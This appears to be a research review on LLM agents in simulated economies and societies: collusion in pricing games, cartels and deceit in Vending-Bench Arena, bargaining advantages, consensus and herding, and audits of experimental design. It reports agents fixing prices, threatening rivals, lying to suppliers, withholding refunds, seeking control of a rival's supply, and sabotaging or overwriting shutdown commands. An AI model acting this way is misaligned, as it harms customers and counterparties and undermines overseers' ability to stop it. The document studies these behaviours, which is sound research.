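index = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is the profit that sellers earn, πN is their profit under competition, and πM is their profit at the monopoly price. If each shop earns $34, the index is (34 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.7, which means the shops have captured 70 percent of the possible gain from not competing. A high index doesn't show how the sellers kept profits high, since sellers that never discover that undercutting is profitable would also get a high score.

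### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano and co-authors had programs set prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with several rounds of low prices that gradually rose again, although nobody had programmed them to collude or retaliate.

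The programs needed a lot of practice, however. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained similar programs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and treated learning as complete only after each program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need about 270 years to complete those rounds alone.

Language models can set prices without such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and co-authors had used. They gave each agent its costs, the notes it had written to itself, and the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits in those rounds. They didn't give it the formula for demand or tell it that its rival was a computer program, and the two agents couldn't exchange messages.

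Every agent's prompt made long-run profit its top priority. One version also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other suggested trying aggressive options and noted that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices and profits were above the competitive level with both versions, but the profitability warning led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

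The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information, since agents with the other prompt answered correctly when the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to, so a company could unintentionally raise its customers' prices by putting a harmless-looking sentence in its agents' prompt. The main result also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

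Fish and colleagues then looked for signs that the agents feared retaliation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such rare mentions would be weak evidence by themselves, but the researchers also rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. When the agent chose again, it set a substantially higher price. The thought of avoiding a price war can therefore raise prices, although the agents rarely wrote it down in those words.

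### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms that could each make two products, A and B. The firms chose quantities rather than prices, and each product sold at

price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Under ordinary competition, each would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products would sell for about 63, and each firm would earn about 1,444 a round. If each firm made only its cheaper product and behaved as a monopolist, it would make 60 units, sell them for 70 each and earn 1,800. The buyers would lose a third of their surplus, which is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what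 they paid.

The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with the whole market for one product, and the buyers' surplus was 27 percent below the competitive level. The cost advantage gave the firms some reason to specialise, but it doesn't fully explain this, because they also divided the market when their costs were 49 and 50. Several of the six models tested still divided the market when costs were equal. Only a few models also restricted production enough to hurt buyers.

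Firms that had left a market never returned, although by the formula above a firm could have earned an extra 200 in one round by selling 20 units in its rival's market. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents understood that the rival would retaliate. Alternatively, the agents may have stayed out from habit, since each one reread its own plans every round and saw only the last 15 rounds of results. Forcing one firm back into the market for a single round and seeing how its rival responds would help distinguish the two explanations.

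### When a rule forbids it

In all these experiments, the agents had instructions to make money and no rule against colluding, so keeping prices high or dividing the market was a good way to do what they were asked. It would be more worrying if agents colluded after being told not to, and results conflict on whether this happens.

Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The prices in the table come from their experiments. The profit index is calculated from those prices and assumes that demand follows the same formula as in Fish and colleagues' market. That market has the same competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92.

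| Two sellers told to value future profit | Average price | Compared with the competitive price | Profit index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | $1.79 | +22% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.31 | +57% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, with the instruction to avoid collusion | $1.04 | −29% | −1.8 |

GPT-5-mini's prices were so far above the monopoly price that the sellers would have lost most of the benefit of colluding, even though the prices look like the worst collusion in the table. Buyers would have been badly hurt for very little extra profit. The instruction brought the price down to $1.04, which was below the ordinary competitive level. Each unit cost $1 to make, so the sellers earned far less than ordinary competitors would. A company would therefore have a strong reason to delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues note that outsiders may be unable to check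 whether it is there.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, got the opposite result in Lin and colleagues' two-product market. They compared 90 runs without rules, 90 with a prompt that banned collusion, and 90 with penalties. The ban brought no reliable improvement. In the penalty runs, software checked the public market results for evidence of coordination and applied sanctions from a published list, but never directly changed the agents' decisions. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50 percent) without rules to 5 runs (5.6 percent) with penalties.

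Differences in the models or in the wording of the bans could explain the conflict, and the markets may matter too. An agent that must not collude on price has the obvious option of charging less, but an agent that specialises in its cheaper product may not recognise that doing so is collusion. Penalties can work either way. In the example of the two shops, a fine of more than $20 a day would make the high price a losing choice, so a shop that cared only about money would drop it. The success of penalties is therefore good news for regulators, but it doesn't show that the agents accepted the rule.

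*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) both describe a study in which sellers using GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight. Urgency could keep prices coordinated even while a regulator was watching. The survey also warns against relying on agents' written reasoning to catch collusion. In one comparison it describes, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

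### A year of running vending machines

The pricing and production experiments are repeated games. Agents remember past rounds, but their earlier results don't change the choices available to them. A seller can't use its profits to buy up the supply of drinks or drive a rival into debt. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize economic simulations in general as small and constrained.

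Vending-Bench Arena, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, is a small, persistent world. Each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its cash, stock, notes and dealings with others carry over from day to day. All the machines are at the same location. Agents negotiate with suppliers, set prices and handle complaints, and they can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, the agents know their rivals are AIs, but human names hide which model runs each machine.

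The agents' goal is to finish with as much money as possible. The prompt also includes a threat to shut down agents that make less profit than the others, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model. Both the goal and the threat give an agent reason to make money, and neither sets an upper limit on how much.

#### Price agreements

Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its rivals. Its successor, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, but less often. In one run described in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened to retaliate against agents that broke an agreement, as the theory describes, telling one by email that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" for a price war.

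*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. This is only part of the explanation, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

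Fable 5 colluded but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and says it won simply by charging less.

The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved worse. In July 2026, it played against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

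Each seller has an incentive to break a price truce. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns an average of about 22 cents for every bottle that any of them sells. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller at $2.14 could earn 64 cents on nearly every bottle until the others noticed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. In the 24 July round, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

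#### Rivals, suppliers and customers

Some agents went further and tried to control a rival. Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, which would have let it dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Mythos Preview had already done something similar.

Trying to control a rival's supplies comes closer to power seeking than anything in the pricing games, because that control would help with many goals besides making money. It was also a sensible way to do what the prompt asked. To separate these two explanations, Andon Labs could give an agent a fixed profit target and see whether it still tries to make its rivals dependent after reaching the target.

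Agents also cheated suppliers and customers. Opus 4.6 falsely told one supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40 percent discount. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Opus 4.8 was an exception. It fixed prices, but Andon Labs found no cases of it lying or trying to control a rival. It was also worse at business, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had.

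#### What the agents knew

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that price-fixing was wrong or might be illegal. Fable 5 called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that it might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals.

The simulation seems to have had no explicit ban on coordinating prices. Opus 4.8 reasoned that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour but that the rules didn't forbid coordination, and went ahead. The Arena cartels are therefore another example of the collusion that a profit-only instruction encourages, but they are more troubling than the GPT-4 results because the models had identified the law and disregarded it.

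The models also often knew that no real people would be hurt. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In other runs, Opus 4.8 refused to collude because collusion was probably against the rules, and Andon Labs concluded that the model was avoiding punishment rather than acting on principle. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, but it may equally have learned a firm rule against fraud and a weaker one against cartels.

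### Stronger models trading with weaker ones

In Melting Pot, trained agents exploited partners who were willing to cooperate. In trade, an agent can also gain at another's expense just by bargaining better. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a setting for studying this, in which AI agents for shoppers search for businesses, question the agents that represent them, sometimes haggle and then buy. Researchers can measure how much the shoppers benefit and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation and bias. The shoppers and businesses are invented. The software follows a purchase from search to payment rather than a rivalry over months, so it is neither a repeated pricing game nor a persistent world like the Arena.

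*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested bargaining between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. When a stronger model faced a weaker one from the same family, such as GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini, they always reached a deal and captured 96.8 percent of the possible joint gains, about the same as evenly matched pairs. The stronger model took a larger share, whether buying or selling, by holding out for more rounds. Between models from different companies, the more capable one didn't reliably do better, so bargaining skill depends on more than general ability.

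Patience can also be profitable in pricing games. Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion. In a typical run, the larger model held its price steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed it. The larger model then settled at about $1.75, just below the smaller one's $1.80. Under the same demand formula as before, the larger model would have earned about 15 percent more profit than the smaller one. The smaller model still earned more than it would have under competition, so both models gained at the buyers' expense.

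The most realistic test used people's own belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents negotiated for them without further help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, including the one whose deals people carried out. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

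For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers push the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. Opus did not need to lie to get these prices. Telling the agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

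The people who lost out mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A seller in the Arena can see that a rival has undercut it, but a person whose agent sold a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

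## What changes with more agents and stronger models

In Anthropic's market, a stronger model got better prices for the same goods. Using stronger models, adding agents and running a simulation for longer may each affect power seeking differently.

Adding agents without changing anything else is hard. If a village grows from 10 residents to 1,000 and the harvest stays the same, food becomes scarce, and hunger also affects the results. If the harvest grows too, the villagers need more land and live farther apart. The same rule can also have a different effect in a larger population. An Emergence World resident needs seven votes to pass a proposal, but in a town of 1,000 it would need 700.

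### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group settles on a shared habit. They ran groups of 24 copies of the same language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt contains the agent's last five encounters but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

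With three of the four models, all agents in the group were using the same letter by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as fast, after adjusting for group size.

Groups also favoured some letters when the individual agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with a coin toss, so a developer who tested one fresh copy of the model would have found no preference. By an agent's third encounter, the figure was 56.3 percent. Part of the shift came from agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q 45 percent of the time. M then produced more matches, so more agents adopted it.

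Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other one. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2. However, the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters instead of five, so they forgot the old letter sooner, which may explain some of the difference. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without any pressure.

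The stubborn agents followed a fixed rule and gained nothing by winning, so the result shows how easily some populations can be steered, but not whether any agent would try to steer them. The groups had only 24 or 48 members, so we can't tell whether 20 stubborn agents could convert 1,000.

### When groups are too large to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that some models stop agreeing when the group gets too large. Their agents choose between two equally good opinions, A and B. One agent at a time reads a list of everyone else's current opinion and chooses again. For most models, the chance that it chooses A is close to

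P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents who favour A minus the number who favour B, divided by the size of the group. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60 agents out of 100 favour A and the other 40 favour B, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then chooses A 69 percent of the time, while an agent with β = 0.5 chooses it 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

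For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for quick agreement rises roughly as half the natural logarithm of the group's size. The two values meet at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found no limit for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. GPT-4o's majority force also stopped falling when Itkin gave it the number of agents on each side. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from misreading long lists. That may not be quite right, because GPT-4o could still tell which opinion was more common when that was the only question. It seems to have lost track of the count only when it also had to choose. Under either explanation, the limit is better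 evidence about older models and long prompts than about societies.

This probably explains why Ashery and colleagues' groups of 200 had no trouble. Their agents read five past encounters regardless of group size, so larger groups didn't make the prompt longer.

Who can talk to whom also matters. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that open models mostly failed to agree unless they could communicate with the whole group, and that talking only to neighbours often reduced agreement. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that networked agents usually did agree. The outcome depended mainly on the topic and the model's own biases, and hardly at all on the agents' starting opinions, so a central position would have been of little use to an agent that wanted to impose its view.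 A classical model of opinion predicts instead that the best-connected members will have the most influence.

### Thousands of agents

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city of 10,000 residents who commute, work, shop and send messages. A typical resident had about 492 interactions a day, but 466 of these were requests for data about the city and only 9 were messages to other residents. The social experiments had far fewer residents, between 200 and 1,000 in those where the paper reports a number.

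One of these experiments gave every resident $1,000 a month. Consumption rose and depression fell, but neither result shows whether a few residents ended up with most of the money. Another experiment provides slightly more evidence about influence. Suspending accounts that repeatedly spread inflammatory messages worked better than cutting the connections those messages travelled along. A few accounts may have done much of the spreading, though the researchers had chosen where to plant the first messages.

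*OASIS* (2024), a simulation of social media, comes closer to testing the effect of population size because it varied the number of agents and kept the other settings the same. With 100 agents, giving a false post an initial dislike made no difference to the replies. With 10,000, replies to disliked posts expressed more disagreement. In another test, the same 196 users gave more varied advice when they belonged to a larger population. These effects of size concern opinions rather than control over scarce resources.

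Adding agents doesn't always change the results. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), groups of 25, 50 and 100 gave similar results. Only groups of 10 behaved differently, because each agent talked to five others, which is most of the other members in a group that small.

*OASIS* also ran a version with a million ordinary agents, each with a 1 percent chance of acting at each of 60 steps. The chance that an agent never acted was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, so more than half a million agents probably did nothing. Another 196 core agents had many followers and were ten times as likely to act at each step, so the designers had decided in advance who would be influential.

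Lee and colleagues point out that the AgentSociety residents have cooperative goals and live under rules fixed by the designers. The largest worlds give language-model agents little to compete for, while the worlds with theft, starvation or votes to buy have had at most a few dozen agents. Neural MMO has both many agents and scarce resources, and its agents ranged farther as their numbers grew, but they are trained in the game rather than built on language models, and they can't bargain or make laws.

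### Most agents never meet

A group of N agents has N(N − 1) directed pairs, counting A's influence on B separately from B's influence on A. Ten agents have 90 pairs and 1,000 have 999,000. If each agent sends the same number of messages as the group grows, contact between any two of them becomes rare.

| Population | Directed pairs | Messages | Average per pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Civ50: 50 agents, three hours | 2,450 | 5,900 | 2.4 |
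| 1,000 agents messaging at the same rate | 999,000 | 118,000 | 0.12 |
| AgentSociety: 10,000 agents, one day | 99,990,000 | 90,800 | 0.0009 |

The table counts one recipient per message. If the Civ50 messages had gone to random recipients, about 9 percent of pairs would have had no contact. The actual share was probably higher, because many messages went to Ada. With 1,000 agents and random recipients, the share would be 89 percent. At AgentSociety's rate, it would take three years to reach an average of one message per pair.

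Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, ran the AgentSociety software with 30,000 agents. In each round of five simulated minutes, there was only about one message for every 400 agents. The software passed this test of speed, but with so few messages, the run offers little evidence about whether agents bully each other or form alliances.

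Pairs of agents in Civ50 exchanged an average of 2.4 messages, which is barely enough to reveal a dominance hierarchy. Among 1,000 agents, most pairs would have no messages to study. An agent can still influence many others through something everyone reads, as Ada did with the settlement plan. In large populations, researchers should therefore look at who controls the noticeboard, the ranking or the rules, which is often the designers.

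In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some worlds, each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its own appeal did, with all 13 models tested. Early agents had a large influence simply because they came first, much as Ada did.

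Each of these worlds had 720 agents, and the researchers ran eight for every model and condition. Different songs became popular in different worlds, so a single world could have been badly misleading despite its hundreds of agents. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n related agents are worth:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour. If ρ is 0.1, ten agents give about as much information as five independent ones, and 1,000 give about as much as ten. Some correlation is almost certain, because copies of one model behave similarly and agents in one world react to the same events. Running the simulation again adds much more information than adding more copies to the same run.

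Small populations also make inequality estimates imprecise. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.58 among 22 participants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.72. The towns in Emergence World had even fewer residents, and their coefficients of 0.48 for the Claude town and 0.59 for the mixed town would both fall within that interval.

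### Stronger models

Hashemi and colleagues provide the best comparison of weaker and stronger models in one world. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability followed the crowd less. Models without a reasoning mode strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent judgment as those with one. GPT-5 was close to a human benchmark when songs were sorted by popularity, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far as people did.

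This seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues, who found that stronger models followed the majority more. But their agents had no reason to prefer either opinion, whereas an agent can judge a song's lyrics for itself. Stronger models may be better at telling when the crowd's view is worth following. If so, an early leader could organise them more easily but would have more trouble misleading them.

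Aggression and collusion don't consistently rise or fall as models get stronger. In the standard version of the Sugarscape trials without food, only GPT-4o killed more often than its smaller relative. Results also varied among models from the same developer. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than Opus 4.6, but the later Fable 5 did so more often. GPT-5.5 stayed out of cartels, while GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a truce and then undercut it. GPT-5 soon drained the pool as a king in Borah's experiment, while the older GPT-4o kept it going.

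There is less evidence on how deception changes as models get stronger. Opus 4.6 lied to a supplier, and Andon Labs did not catch Opus 4.8 lying, but that compares only two models from one developer. The first season of Emergence World compared models from different companies rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same model.

More capable models do better at bargaining, at least within a model family. But in Hansen and colleagues' energy economy, the larger models spent more than they earned even when every model paid the same price per token.

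In the 2017 experiments with trained agents, larger networks fought more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, which suggests a reason for these mixed results. Greater ability may help language models do whatever their instructions and world reward, and each developer's training may also influence how they behave.

### Longer runs

Smallville ran for two simulated days, Project Sid for a few hours and Emergence World for 15 days. They also used different models, worlds and numbers of agents, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of run length by comparing them. Akkil and colleagues gave all five Emergence World towns the same 15 days, so that experiment doesn't compare run lengths either.

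Watching one run over time is more informative. The Claude town's false pleas appeared only in the second week, so some behaviour takes time to appear. But an early advantage doesn't necessarily fade. Ashery and colleagues' groups kept a convention indefinitely once they had settled on it. In the human experiment that Hashemi and colleagues adapted, the songs' popularity moved closer to their real appeal as choices accumulated, but the language models in the adapted version corrected themselves less.

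Past events affect agents only if something preserves them. When Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of earlier conversations, only the last few conversations affected its opinion. An agent might therefore stop reacting to a slight from last week but still be bound by a law passed then, or still lack the credits it lost.

A controlled test would run the same town for 5, 15 and 60 days without telling residents when the run will end, so that they can't wait until the last day to act greedily, as GPT-4o's king did.

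### Which trends hold up

The evidence supports two trends as models get stronger: they can reach agreement in larger groups, and they are less likely to follow a crowd against their own judgment. It doesn't support a general rise or fall in aggression, collusion or deception. There is some evidence that larger populations of agents herd more, but no comparable evidence on whether they hoard or dominate more.

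Testing that would mean running towns of 10, 100 and 1,000 residents several times each, with the same amount of food and the same number of neighbours per resident. Cost is an obstacle, since 1,000 residents would be roughly a hundred times as expensive to run as the ten in Emergence World.

Itkin's method reduces the computation needed by replacing each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of a language model's decisions. It works well when all agents respond to one shared figure, such as the inflation rate. It is least reliable when agents respond to particular neighbours and remember what those neighbours did, which is how grudges, alliances and hierarchies form.

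## Whether the agents or the experiment produce the behaviour

Bigger towns and more runs would make these results more precise, but would not show whether the agents or the set-up produced them. If the prompt encourages residents to build up influence, a thousand runs will only confirm that the model follows prompts. A set-up can also produce the result in less obvious ways, through the tools it offers, its resemblance to a famous experiment, or the layout of a paragraph.

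### Asking for power and getting it

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) compared how models behave with and without instructions to seek power. It gave seven models routine jobs on a Linux computer, such as fixing a service or creating a user account, and used an AI judge to look for actions that went beyond what the job required. After correcting for the judge's errors, it found power seeking in 0 to 5.6 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Threatening to terminate a model that failed too many tasks did not clearly raise the rate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to stop, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

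The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 5.6 percent is a share of tasks and the 100 percent is a share of runs. An ordinary run had ten tasks. If the flags were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 5.6 percent per task would mean that about 44 percent of ordinary runs contained at least one flagged task.

An unclear prompt can also lead a model to resist shutdown. In one test, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway that it should let itself be shut down, but some models sabotage the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

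Ambiguity probably doesn't explain every case. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports large differences among thirteen models across more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions changed the results, but so did moving the instruction to a different part of the prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp*, which is generally critical of such experiments, notes that models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command after being explicitly told not to.

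### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits a much broader set of studies, all of which use groups of language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. The auditors registered their plan in advance and searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They assessed 576 studies from 350 papers against six principles, whose initials give the audit its name. The figures below come from the September 2026 version and exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

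| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---:|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researchers | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
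| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

Fourteen studies (2.4 percent) met all six principles, while 91.1 percent clearly broke at least one. The rest had gaps in their reporting.

The auditors had six language models check each study's prompts for steering. On average, the models judged that 50.6 percent of the prompts constrained the outcome, but Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 percent and GPT-5.6 flagged 72 percent. On 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human verdicts averaged 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often treated an assigned personality as steering when people did not. Steering is evidently common, but the estimate that it affects half of all studies is rough.

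The auditors also reran five published experiments after changing the features they objected to. In one, two agents start with a piece of fake news. The agents then talk to randomly chosen others, reflect on what they heard and decide whether to believe it. The original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56 percent of agents believed the fake news. Without it, 33 percent did, and many agents asked for independent verification. A gap of 16 points remained when the auditors reworded both prompts, so the difference wasn't only due to phrasing.

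Another experiment tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people avoid unbalanced relationships, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original version, three agents saw labels showing who liked whom and had to say whether their new opinion of each agent was positive or negative. About 61 percent of the resulting groups were balanced. When the auditors hid the labels, gave the agents more varied profiles and let them work out the relationships through conversation, the share fell to 34 percent.

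They also tested these changes separately. Making the theory harder to recognise lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, and varied profiles lowered it by 14. Conversation alone made almost no difference. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new one, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the problem and kept both friends.

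At least one finding held after the redesign. In a simulation of a growing social network, some agents still became far more popular than others. The auditors chose five experiments that had public code, broke at least one principle and were presented as resembling human behaviour, so we can't infer how many of the other studies would fail the same test.

### Recognising the experiment

Experiment recognition is a model's ability to infer from its instructions what an experiment is meant to test. To measure it, the auditors showed six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to identify the experiment. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases, but the rate varied greatly by type of study.

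| Kind of study | Number of studies | Recognition rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All strategic games and social dilemmas | 104 | 84% |
| Public goods and shared resources (part of the group above) | 28 | 91% |
| Markets and prices | 33 | 62% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 10 | 25% |

This matters most for the commons experiments, such as GovSim's lake and Borah's shared pool, which closely resemble textbook problems. The auditors also single out Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape as easy for models to recognise. Towns like Emergence World seem less vulnerable, although the 25 percent comes from very few studies. Judging by the percentages, probably only eight of the ten gave enough information to assess. A model may also recognise that a town is simulated without identifying what the researchers want to find out.

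The auditors' earlier review of 39 studies, which used older models such as GPT-4o, found a recognition rate of 50.8 percent. They take the rise to 65.2 percent as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the studies changed too. Giving both generations of models the same prompts would show how much of the rise comes from the models.

A model can also recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this problem about Ashery and colleagues' experiment, in which agents had to agree on a letter. Given the prompt, a model recognised a coordination game and predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be mirroring their training data, and suggested inventing a game that no model could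 have seen.

The experimenters answered in a *Reply* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When asked, the models assumed they were facing a single opponent and recommended repeating whatever had worked. If every agent had rigidly followed this advice, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game. The experimenters concede that recognition may be a serious problem in other games. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects it, most models said they had based their choices on existing research.

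Broader evidence also suggests that models can know an experiment's result without reproducing it. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested models on 30 experiments based on classic human studies. The best score for predicting the direction of an effect was 0.847, but the best score for reproducing it with simulated participants was 0.453. If agents recognise an experiment, that is therefore a reason to suspect the result, and the agents that cited Heider show that the suspicion is sometimes right, but recognition alone isn't enough to dismiss the result.

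### Stories, tools and software

Imitation can produce behaviour that looks like a calculated search for power. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training texts differed in how they portrayed AI. The researchers gave the models choices in which the misaligned action was useful, for example because it avoided shutdown or gained resources. The portrayals of AI in the training texts changed how often the models chose that action. Adding examples of well-behaved AI helped much more than only filtering the training data.

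This is strong evidence that stories about AI can shape its behaviour, though it comes from small models making isolated choices. The evidence from many-agent worlds is mixed. Calling Sugarscape a game may have made GPT-4o less violent, but neutral labels barely changed how Borah's kings behaved.

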